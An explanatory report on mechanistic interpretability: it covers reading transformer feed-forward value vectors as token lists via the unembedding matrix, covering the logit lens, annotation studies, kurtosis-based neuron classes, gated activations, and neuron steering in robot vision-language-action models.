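# Interpreting feed-forward value vectors by projecting them onto words or robot actions

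## What are value vectors, and where do they sit in a transformer?

A value vector is a fixed list of numbers inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots and many recent robot controllers. A small transformer holds tens of thousands of value vectors. Each belongs to one neuron, and whenever that neuron is active, the model adds a multiple of the vector to its running calculation. The matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a prediction can also turn a value vector into a ranking of words. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, whose ranking has "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" near the top. This neuron may make words about food and drink more likely. Interpretability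 researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use such rankings to label neurons and to choose which ones to switch on or off.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up a vector for each input token, and in the largest GPT-2 that vector has 1,600 entries. The model then keeps one running vector of the same length at every position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays there unless a later layer cancels it. At any depth in the network, the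 stream is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

A transformer's layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. The feed-forward layer, which contains the value vectors, then works on each position separately.

After the last block, the model rescales the final residual-stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives each vocabulary entry a score called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable (*e*² ≈ 7.4).

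In this report, "value vectors" means the fixed vectors of the feed-forward layer. Attention layers also have value vectors, but the model computes those from each token, so they change with the input.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum

Each neuron of a feed-forward layer has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, both as long as the residual-stream vector. Given an input x, the layer computes the dot product x·kᵢ, which is large when x points in the same direction as the key. It passes that number through a simple nonlinear function f, for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. What comes out is the neuron's activation, mᵢ(x) = f(x·kᵢ). The layer multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results:

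FFN(x) = m₁(x)v₁ + m₂(x)v₂ + … = Σᵢ mᵢ(x) vᵢ

(Some models also add a constant vector, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with value vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃. If their activations at the end of one sentence are 0, 2 and 0.5, the layer adds 2v₂ + 0.5v₃ to the residual stream. If the activations at the end of another sentence are 1.5, 0 and 0.5, it adds 1.5v₁ + 0.5v₃. Only the activations differ between the two sentences, because the value vectors are weights and stay fixed after training. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore examine every value vector without running the model. But examining them doesn't reveal when the model uses each vector or how strongly, because that depends on the activations.

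Real layers are much wider. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which makes 36,864 value vectors. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed this out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), when most research was about attention. If the residual stream has d entries, a feed-forward layer usually has 4d neurons, each with two vectors of length d. That makes 8d² weights, compared with 4d² in the attention layer beside it.

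Many newer models use "gated" feed-forward layers, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). These layers compute the activations differently but still output a sum of value vectors weighted by them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes each neuron in such a layer as having two vectors for reading its input and one for writing its output. The writing vector is the value vector. The activation is mᵢ(x) = σ(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x), where gᵢ and uᵢ are the two reading vectors and σ is a nonlinear function. Because uᵢ·x can be negative, the activation can be negative too. The layer then subtracts the value vector, which makes the words at the top of its list less likely.

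### The logit lens

The practice of reading a transformer's intermediate states as words goes back to nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). GPT-2 multiplies only its final state by the output matrix, and nostalgebraist tried the same multiplication on the earlier states. This often produced sensible words, though nothing guarantees that it will. The earliest layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved with depth, often coming close to the final answer well before the last layer. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess for the next piece was "oreceptor" until later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive".

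The post called the trick the logit lens and suggested why it works. Each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Nostalgebraist cautioned that the lens shows part of what is in the internal states, which probably also contain information that no list of tokens reveals.

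Later work found that the method's main weakness is its assumption of shared coordinates. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design. The tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, succeeded on the same text. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a "Jacobian lens". The researchers measured how a small change at a given layer alters the final state, averaged the effect over a thousand prompts, and applied the resulting matrix before the unembedding matrix. The logit lens in effect assumes that this matrix changes nothing. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), by outside researchers, replicated the paper's core claims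 on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, including that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both work and that the Jacobian lens works better. The logit lens is therefore still useful, but less so in early layers.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

The logit lens decodes a state, which exists only while the model is processing text. Geva and colleagues applied the same multiplication to the model's weights. They noticed that the feed-forward formula resembles an older design called a key-value memory, which compares an input with a set of keys and outputs a blend of the values that go with the best-matching keys. The only difference is that the older design forces the blending coefficients to add up to one. From this resemblance, they conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that the matching value vector represents the words likely to follow that pattern.

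They had good evidence for the conjecture about keys. They took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, picked 160 neurons at random, and, for each one, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were more often about a topic, and one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

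The conjecture about values did less well. For each neuron, the researchers compared the top word of the value vector with the word that actually came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate climbed from layer 11, but only to 3.5 percent. That is still too high to be chance, since it is thousands of times the rate for random guessing from a vocabulary of about 270,000 words. The test was also strict, because it used a single word and a single text per neuron. When the researchers took the 100 value vectors with the most confident top words and looked at 50 texts for each, 46 had at least one match. Match rates varied widely. One neuron's top word, "each", was the next word in 68 percent of its texts, while another's, "jail", was the next word in 4 percent.

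A feed-forward layer's prediction comes from a blend of many value vectors, although the word "memory" can suggest that the layer looks up one entry and returns it. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. For at least 68 percent of the inputs, the top word of the layer's output was not the top word of any of its value vectors.

Two years later, Geva and colleagues changed the claim. They described these weights, which they called value vectors, as raising the probability of a whole concept, such as breakfast or pronouns, rather than one particular next word. They reported that this held in lower layers too. People who read off a neuron's words today usually have this version in mind, but the memory idea can be applied in other ways. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) contrasts the neuron-by-neuron reading with one by Meng and colleagues. In their reading, all of a layer's activations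 together form a single key, which the output matrix maps to a single value, so an individual value vector need not mean anything.

*MemoryLLM* (2026) objects that such analyses need extensive searches through data after training and reveal only indirect information about the inputs. The objection is reasonable for the keys, since finding out what activates a neuron requires running a lot of text through the model. A value vector's word list can be computed from the weights alone, but checking that the list describes what the neuron does also requires data.

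### Neurons that do several jobs

If 3.6 patterns per neuron is typical, a short label makes a neuron seem simpler than it is. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it helps represent several unrelated things. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2 percent) accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation.

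A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it represented more than two, but the extra features interfered with one another. For example, five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. If features seldom occur together, the network can filter out these faint false signals with a threshold. If they often do, the false signals add up and outweigh the benefit of representing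 extra features.

A neuron can also come to respond to several situations without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron turns on for only one situation, the model's average error (its cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on for two, the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favors a neuron that responds to two situations.

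A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text adds the same value vector in either case, so its word list may mix unrelated words or reflect only one of its functions. When a concept is spread over many neurons, it may not appear in any single neuron's list.

### Robots and learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that expresses a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents one concept. It is the main alternative to interpreting neurons directly, but learning the dictionary takes a lot of data.

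That requirement is a serious obstacle in robotics. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, which many VLA models encode as special tokens in their vocabulary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) analyzed the feed-forward output of two VLA models as a sum of value vectors. They chose to study single neurons, knowing that these separate concepts less well than an SAE can, because robot data is scarce and expensive, an SAE's results vary with its training data, and value vectors need no extra training data.

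Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on three questions. Do the word lists accurately describe what the neurons do when the model runs? If someone picks neurons by their lists and changes their activations, does the model's text or the robot's movement change as expected from the lists? And does a learned dictionary do these jobs better, by enough to justify training it?

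## How is a value vector turned into a list of tokens?

The token list comes from one matrix multiplication followed by a sort. The unembedding matrix E has one row per token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as a value vector. If e_w is the row for token w, the dot product e_w·vᵢ is the score that neuron i's value vector gives to that token. Multiplying by the whole matrix produces all the scores at once:

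rᵢ = E vᵢ

In the smallest GPT-2, a value vector has 768 entries, so projecting it onto the 50,257 tokens takes about 39 million multiplications. Projecting all 36,864 value vectors takes about 1.4 trillion, which a modern graphics card can finish in seconds.

Sorting the scores puts the tokens the vector promotes most at the top and those it suppresses most at the bottom. Many researchers look only at the top. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer from Meta that displays both ends, as "promoted" and "suppressed" concepts.

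### From scores to a name

A list of 50,257 scores is too long to read, so researchers shorten it to a length that suits their purpose. Geva and colleagues kept 30 tokens for people to interpret. Häon and colleagues kept 5 to group neurons by meaning, 10 to search for keywords, 30 to look for patterns and 100 to count action tokens.

A list often contains fewer distinct words than tokens, because "thank", "Thank" and " thank" (with a leading space) are separate vocabulary entries. For one value vector in the 24-layer version of GPT-2, the top ten tokens are spellings of three words: "thank", "thanks" and "congratulations".

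The last step is to name the pattern. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for anything that at least four of the 30 tokens had in common, describe it, and class it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). Each list took 8.5 minutes on average. In one example from their Wikipedia-trained model, the annotator assigned 24 of the 30 words to "positions/directions", including "front", "ahead", "rear" and "northbound". The annotator put three more under "naming", although the instructions required at least four words per pattern. To help with unfamiliar words, the researchers had automatically attached dictionary definitions, but some were for the wrong sense, such as "prior" defined as the head of a religious order.

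Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model name directions that they extracted from neurons' weights. The prompt contained each direction's top 50 tokens and the texts that matched it best, so the names don't rest on the weights alone. The researchers also proposed a way to estimate whether a list will show a single concept before anyone reads it. They calculated the kurtosis of the tokens' scores, which is high when a few scores are far from the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A vector that gave ten of GPT-2's tokens the same high score and all the others zero would have a kurtosis of about 5,000. Avrahamy and colleagues compared value vectors that earlier researchers had identified as encoding one concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B, two open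 language models.

"Glitch tokens" can distort this measure. They occur so rarely in training that their embeddings stay poorly trained, and some of these embeddings end up with extreme lengths. A very long row of E can produce a large score whatever the token means, so Avrahamy and colleagues masked known glitch tokens when they searched for directions with high kurtosis.

### Why the ranking does not depend on the input

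Geva and colleagues justified reading the list as a set of promoted tokens with a short derivation. Let x be the residual-stream vector just before neuron i adds its contribution. If the model made its prediction at that moment, the probability of token w would be

p(w | x) = exp(e_w·x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(e_u·x) over every token u in the vocabulary. The neuron then adds mᵢvᵢ, its activation times its value vector. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability becomes

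p(w | x + mᵢvᵢ) = exp(e_w·x) × exp(mᵢ e_w·vᵢ) / Z(x + mᵢvᵢ)

Before normalization, the neuron multiplies each token's probability by exp(mᵢ e_w·vᵢ). Geva and colleagues call e_w·vᵢ the static score, because it depends only on the weights. They call mᵢ the dynamic coefficient, which changes with the input but not with the token. Multiplying the static scores by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the tokens rank the same way for every input that gives the neuron a positive activation.

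The normalizing term Z cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. The neuron multiplies the odds of token a over token b by exp(mᵢ(e_a − e_b)·vᵢ), so only the differences between scores matter. A token's probability rises only if its factor is larger than the average factor over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Geva and colleagues' description of a positive score as raising a token's probability is therefore not strictly correct.

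The ranking also doesn't show how much the neuron matters for a given input. To measure this, Geva and colleagues multiply the static score by the activation and call the result the effective score. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, used the same product to estimate how much each neuron in a multilingual model helped to produce the correct answer. A related measure ignores the tokens. It multiplies the size of the activation by the length of the value vector to get the size of the neuron's addition, then expresses that as a share of all the additions in the layer. By this measure, the ten largest contributors in a layer typically supplied about 5 percent of the total in Geva and colleagues' models. That is a lot for 0.24 percent of the neurons, but the others supplied most of the total, so even an accurate token list describes only a small part of what a layer does.

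### A worked example

Suppose a model has a residual stream with three entries and a vocabulary of four words. One of its neurons has the value vector v = (1, 0.5, −1). The score for "up" is 2×1 + 0×0.5 + (−1)×(−1) = 3, and the other scores are calculated the same way. If the stream starts at zero, every word initially has a probability of 25 percent. The last three columns give the probabilities after the neuron adds its value vector scaled by an activation of 0.1, 2 or −2.

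| Token | Row of E | Score | Activation 0.1 | Activation 2 | Activation −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | (2, 0, −1) | 3 | 30.9% | 95.0% | 0.01% |
| high | (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 26.6% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| cup | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 22.9% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| down | (−1, 1, 1) | −1.5 | 19.7% | 0.01% | 95.0% |

The token list is "up, high, cup, down", and a reader would probably name the neuron "upward". An activation of 2 multiplies the odds of "up" over "cup" by e^(2×3) = e⁶, or about 403. An activation of −2 divides those odds by about 403 and reverses the order of the list.

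The row for "high" shows why a positive score doesn't guarantee a higher probability. At an activation of 0.1, "high" gains a little. At an activation of 2, it falls from 25 percent to under 5, because "up" gains so much more.

The model won't necessarily output the token at the top of the list, either. If earlier layers had put the logit of "cup" 7 above that of "up", the odds in favor of "cup" would start at about 1,100 to 1. An activation of 2 would cut them to 2.7 to 1, so "cup" would still be more likely than "up".

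### What the calculation takes for granted

According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of projection takes little compute but is correlational, since a high score doesn't show that the neuron causes anything. The derivation treats the model as if it made its prediction right after the neuron acted. This is nearly true for a neuron in the last block, but for earlier neurons it depends on several assumptions.

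One assumption, shared with the logit lens, is that all layers use the same coordinates. Training fits E to the stream after the last block, but the projection applies E to value vectors from any block. For this reason, in their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Avrahamy and colleagues used only layers 18 and 22, where the stream lines up best with the unembedding matrix. In Gemma-2-2B, they also included layer 4. That model uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, so the stream starts out in the coordinates that E was fitted to.

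The formula also leaves out the final normalization. Before GPT-2 multiplies by E, it subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales each entry by a learned weight. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) justifies the omission by arguing that normalization changes only the size of an update, not its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation does change only the size, but subtracting the mean and rescaling individual entries can each change the direction and so reorder the list.

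Geva and colleagues tested how much omitting normalization matters by projecting every GPT-2 value vector with and without it and comparing the top 30 tokens. The overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by distinct tokens across both lists, averaged 64.5 percent, which corresponds to 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. The lists from random vectors shared almost no tokens with those from the real ones. Omitting normalization therefore seems harmless for naming a list, but it could easily change which of two particular tokens ranks higher.

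Dividing by the standard deviation changes how strongly a value vector affects the odds between tokens, even when it doesn't change the token order. If the standard deviation in the worked example were 10, an activation of 2 would multiply the odds of "up" over "cup" by about 1.8 (e^0.6) instead of 403.

The derivation also ignores the neuron's effect on later layers, which take what it added as part of their input and can undo it. Suppose a later neuron in the toy model has the key (1, 0, 0) and the value vector (−2, 0, 1). After the first neuron adds 2v = (2, 1, −2), the later neuron has an activation of 2 and adds (−4, 0, 2). The stream is now (−2, 1, 0), which gives "up" a logit of −4 and "down" a logit of 3, so the final ranking is the reverse of the first neuron's token list.

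Real models contain neurons that work somewhat like this. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes. In all 12 language models studied, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen the direction they detected, while those in the last layers tended to weaken it.

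### Negative activations in gated layers

The remaining assumption is that the activation is positive. ReLU's output is always positive or zero, but GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that can go as low as about −0.17. Geva and colleagues found that contributions with these small negative activations were sometimes among the ten largest in a GPT-2 layer.

In gated layers, where the activation is σ(g·x) × (u·x), negative activations can be as large as positive ones. The common designs differ only in σ. GEGLU uses GELU, and SwiGLU uses a similar function, Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), also called SiLU. SwiGLU is now common in language models, including the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Of the 12 models Gerstner and Schütze studied, ten use SwiGLU and the two Gemma models use GEGLU.

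Suppose g·x is 3, so Swish gives about 2.86. If u·x is 0.7, the activation is about 2, and the neuron in the worked example pushes towards "up". Changing u·x to −0.7 makes the activation about −2, and the neuron pushes just as hard towards "down". The activation can also have the opposite sign to u·x. This happens when g·x is slightly negative, but the effect is weaker because Swish then gives only a small negative number.

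Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both u and v in a gated neuron would reverse its token list but leave its behavior unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Which tokens appear at the top of the list is therefore partly an accident of training. To tell which tokens the neuron usually promotes, one has to run text through the model and record the sign of the neuron's activation.

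Rules carried over from older models can go wrong here. Wang and colleagues counted a neuron as inactive whenever its activation was zero or below, which is sensible for ReLU. But one of their models was a chat version of Llama 2, which uses SwiGLU. In that model, the rule would count a neuron as inactive even when it was strongly subtracting its value vector.

Activations can also be negative in robot models. Häon and colleagues say that both of theirs, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, use GEGLU. OpenVLA's developers started from Llama 2, so SwiGLU seems more likely for that model, but both designs allow negative activations. To steer a robot, Häon and colleagues clamp the chosen activations to a positive number. This guarantees that each neuron's direct effect is to promote the tokens at the top of its list, even if its activation is normally negative.

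### Projecting the other weights

Value vectors are easy to project because the model adds them to the residual stream, and E converts whatever is in the stream into token scores. The other weights are harder to project. A key, for example, affects the model only through its dot product with the stream and is never added to it.

Dar and colleagues extended the method to keys and to the attention layers by rewriting such dot products in terms of tokens. To do this, they needed a way back from token scores to the original vector, that is, a matrix F for which FE is the identity matrix. One exists as long as the vocabulary has at least as many tokens as the stream has entries and no column of E is a combination of the others. For a key k and a stream vector x,

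k·x = k·(FEx) = (Fᵀk)·(Ex)

Ex contains the stream's score for each token, and Fᵀk contains the key's weight on each score. Sorting the tokens by their weights in Fᵀk therefore produces a token list for the key.

Many matrices satisfy the requirement. The standard choice would be the pseudo-inverse, but it works badly here because people read only the top of a list. Dar and colleagues projected 300 random vectors, kept only the 1,000 highest entries of each projection, and checked how well the shortened projections reproduced the original dot products. The pseudo-inverse scored 0.10, while the transpose of E, which isn't a true inverse, scored 0.83. They therefore used the transpose, which turns the key's projection into Ek, the same formula as for a value vector. When they kept many more entries, the pseudo-inverse did better.

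Projecting with the transpose can change the dot product of two vectors. In the toy vocabulary, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a dot product of 0, but their projections have a dot product of −3. Dar and colleagues argue that this error is tolerable in GPT-2 because its embeddings are spread evenly enough over all directions.

An attention head has a matrix that transforms information from one position before the head adds it to another. Projecting this matrix onto the vocabulary gives a table with a row and a column for every token, and the largest entries identify pairs of tokens. One head in GPT-2 medium connects "on" with "behalf" and "under" with "regime". Another completes names, connecting "Hug" with "Hughes".

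Dar and colleagues found some evidence that the shared vocabulary space is real. They used the token space to translate the output of layers from a 24-layer GPT-2, then fed it into the last three layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Without further training, 3 of 11 attempts reached about 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is more than chance would explain, though most attempts failed.

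In another experiment, they compared the small model's weights before and after its training on film reviews and projected the differences. The lists for keys and most attention weights often contained words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the lists for value vectors did not, even though the method was designed for value vectors.

The framework also requires the model to compute its logits with a single matrix. GPT-2 does this, but BERT, an older language model, doesn't, because it has a nonlinear step before its output matrix.

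### Grouping neurons by meaning

Steering a model usually takes several neurons with a similar meaning, which someone has to find among hundreds of thousands. For their experiments on a physical robot, Häon and colleagues searched by keyword, picking for each concept the six value vectors whose top ten tokens contained the keyword most often. This method is quick, but it matches only spelling and ignores the other tokens in the list. For example, one vector in their "low" group has a list that begins "low, high, low, high".

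Dar and colleagues searched by topic instead. They averaged the embeddings of a few related tokens, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", and ranked all the value vectors by their dot product with that average. This is the same as ranking them by their average score on those tokens. In the worked example, the average of the rows for "up" and "high" is (1.5, 0.5, −0.5). Its dot product with v is 2.25, the average of the two tokens' scores, 3 and 1.5. Dar and colleagues also subtracted the average embedding of the whole vocabulary first. This doesn't change the order of tokens in any one vector's list, but it keeps a vector from ranking high just because its scores are high for every token.

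For some of their simulated-robot experiments, Häon and colleagues used a procedure that builds the groups first and attaches a concept afterwards:

1. For each value vector, take the five highest-scoring tokens and apply softmax to their scores, which gives five weights that add up to one.
2. Average the rows of E for those five tokens, using the weights. The result is the vector's "semantic embedding".
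3. Group value vectors whose semantic embeddings are nearest neighbors, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between them. Häon and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 40 neighbors.
4. Average the semantic embeddings in each group to find its center.
5. Look up the embedding of a concept word, such as "up", and select the group whose center is closest to it.

If we keep only the top two tokens in the worked example, softmax gives "up" a weight of 0.82 and "high" a weight of 0.18. The semantic embedding is then about (1.82, 0.18, −0.82). Its cosine with the row for "up" is 0.995, compared with 0.894 for the original value vector. The procedure moves each vector towards its top tokens and discards everything else about it, so the neurons in a group look more similar than they are.

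Häon and colleagues list ten vectors for "up" in OpenVLA. For most of them, nearly all of the top five tokens are forms of "up", but one has "Down" in fifth place and another has an action token in second. The researchers warn that similar tokens don't imply similar behavior, and that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Value vectors can also be compared directly, without using tokens. Geva and colleagues grouped the value vectors of each of their language models into 10,000 clusters by the angles between them, and looked at the token lists only afterwards. Of the clusters that caused the most extreme changes in scores, some were in the upper layers and promoted rare, unlikely tokens, while others were spread over all layers and promoted common tokens such as "the". The vectors in these clusters made up under 2 percent of all value vectors and were active mostly when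 the text was at most three tokens long or the next token was easy to guess. A search by concept word would probably have missed them, since neither kind has a topic.

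## How often do the token lists show a clear concept?

Estimates of how many value vectors have token lists that show a clear concept range from at least a third in GPT-2 to fewer than one in a thousand in Llama 2. Much of the gap comes from different standards for what counts as a clear concept. For GPT-2, people looked for anything a few tokens had in common, while for Llama 2, researchers told a language model to accept only specialized topics.

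### The 2022 annotation study

Geva and colleagues picked ten value vectors at random from every layer of their Wikipedia model, WikiLM, and of the smallest GPT-2. The graduate students read the resulting token lists, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2, and looked for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 tokens in a list. They could label a pattern as semantic or syntactic. For WikiLM they could also label it as names, because names make up a large part of that model's vocabulary.

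For comparison, the researchers projected ten random vectors for each model, drawing their entries from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the entries of the real value vectors. They also projected ten complete feed-forward outputs per layer. The table shows the share of top-30 tokens that fitted a pattern.

| What the researchers projected | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
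| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Complete layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Complete layer outputs, ignoring patterns of stopwords or punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

These are percentages of tokens, not of vectors. In GPT-2, an average of 11 of the 30 tokens in each list fitted a pattern, so the share of lists with any pattern could be as low as 37 percent, if every token in those lists fitted, or as high as 100 percent. For WikiLM, the share is between 55 and 100 percent. The annotators found an average of 1.5 patterns per value vector in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2, so each pattern covered ten or eleven tokens on average.

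The share ranged across layers from 40 to 70 percent in WikiLM and from 20 to 65 percent in GPT-2. Most of the patterns were semantic. This is the evidence for Geva and colleagues' claim that value vectors represent concepts in the lower layers too, but ten vectors are too few to conclude much about any one layer.

Complete layer outputs seem fairly readable if one counts lists of words like "the" and punctuation marks. Without those lists, their tokens fitted patterns less often than the tokens of random vectors did. This supports reading value vectors one at a time.

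Geva and colleagues believed their percentages were underestimates. The annotators saw tokens without context, and many of the tokens were rare words, fragments or words with several meanings. Some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", also required unusual knowledge to recognize. These reasons are plausible, but they apply to the random vectors too.

The percentages are now mainly of historical interest because both models are tiny by current standards and neither has gated layers. Researchers still read value vectors this way, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues cites examples from 2024 and 2025. Häon and colleagues used a similar annotation on robot models.

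### Patterns that appear by chance

The random vectors show how much of the 2022 result could be noise. In WikiLM, the annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random lists, so all the matching tokens there were names. In GPT-2, patterns covered 37 percent of the tokens in real lists and 16 percent in random ones. Semantic patterns covered 24.9 percent in real lists and 4 percent in random ones, which leaves about 12 percent for syntactic patterns in both. Syntactic patterns were therefore no more common in GPT-2's value vectors than in random vectors, and semantic patterns accounted for nearly all of the difference between the totals.

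This control is valuable but small. Ten random vectors give 300 tokens, and the annotators found only about five patterns per model in them.

A simple calculation shows why broad categories are a problem. Suppose that the 30 tokens in a list were a random draw from the vocabulary. The chance that at least four of them belong to a given category depends heavily on the category's size:

| Share of the vocabulary in the category | Chance of at least four in a list of 30 |
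|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 35% |

The rule of four is therefore strict for a narrow topic like mammals and lenient for names or plural nouns. Annotators also choose the category after seeing the list. If they could recognize 20 unrelated categories that each covered 5 percent of the vocabulary, about 70 percent of random lists would meet the rule for at least one category.

Even a random vector often produces a list of related tokens. Tokens with similar meanings or spellings tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, so a vector that gives one of them a high score often gives the others high scores too. This may be why the patterns in GPT-2's random lists were about as large as those in its real ones, at roughly ten tokens each. Given that size, raising the minimum from four tokens to eight would probably not have removed many of the patterns in the random lists.

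Spelling variants make the rule even easier to satisfy. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that a common word often has four, so one word can satisfy the rule by itself. Geva and colleagues' instructions did not tell annotators to count such variants only once, so a list with four spellings of "thank" and 26 unrelated tokens would count as having a pattern. The effect is harmless in some lists. One WikiLM list begins "Her, She, Their, her, she, They, their, they, His", which is nine tokens but five different words, and those five do form a concept.

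### Counting without annotators

Gurnee and colleagues avoided the problem of human judgment by using statistics of the scores. They looked for value vectors with high kurtosis, then checked whether the tokens with extreme scores were at the top or the bottom of the list:

- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small set of tokens. One example raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
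- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron divides much of the vocabulary in two. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. The researchers detected this kind by the high variance of its scores, not by kurtosis.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the angle between the value vector and each token's row in the unembedding matrix, so tokens with unusually long rows had no advantage. A random vector's scores should roughly follow a bell curve, so a very high kurtosis is unlikely to be an accident. But kurtosis doesn't show whether the outlying tokens have anything in common, since ten unrelated tokens can produce the same value as ten animal names. For some neurons, they checked for shared properties with several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit.

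The researchers applied the measure to five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random starting point. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them near the very end. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Such similar results in ten separately trained models are unlikely to be due to chance.

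In 2022, Geva and colleagues had annotators read the top 30 tokens in each list, and argued that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. Gurnee and colleagues later concluded that late layers both promote and suppress concepts. For a suppression neuron in GPT-2, the clear concept is at the bottom of the list, so reading only the top tokens would miss it.

Gerstner and Schütze applied the same categories to OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with gated layers. They classed 1,319 of its 352,256 neurons as prediction neurons, 410 as suppression neurons and 1,000 as partition neurons. Together these make up 0.8 percent of the total, and most are in the final layers.

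The other 99 percent of the lists are not necessarily meaningless, because the researchers chose the cut-offs partly for convenience. They fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance, then set the kurtosis threshold high enough that no neuron fell into two categories. The threshold was about 231 above the value for a bell curve. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a vector would reach it by giving about 200 tokens the same high score and all the others zero. The division between prediction and suppression is also uncertain. Activations in gated layers can be negative, so the researchers guessed each neuron's usual sign from its weights, a method they considered not very trustworthy.

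Gerstner and Schütze also examined six neurons closely and found a readable set of tokens for each, such as forms of "review" or "again". They mostly chose the neurons with the highest kurtosis in their category and warn that the results may not apply to polysemantic neurons or earlier layers.

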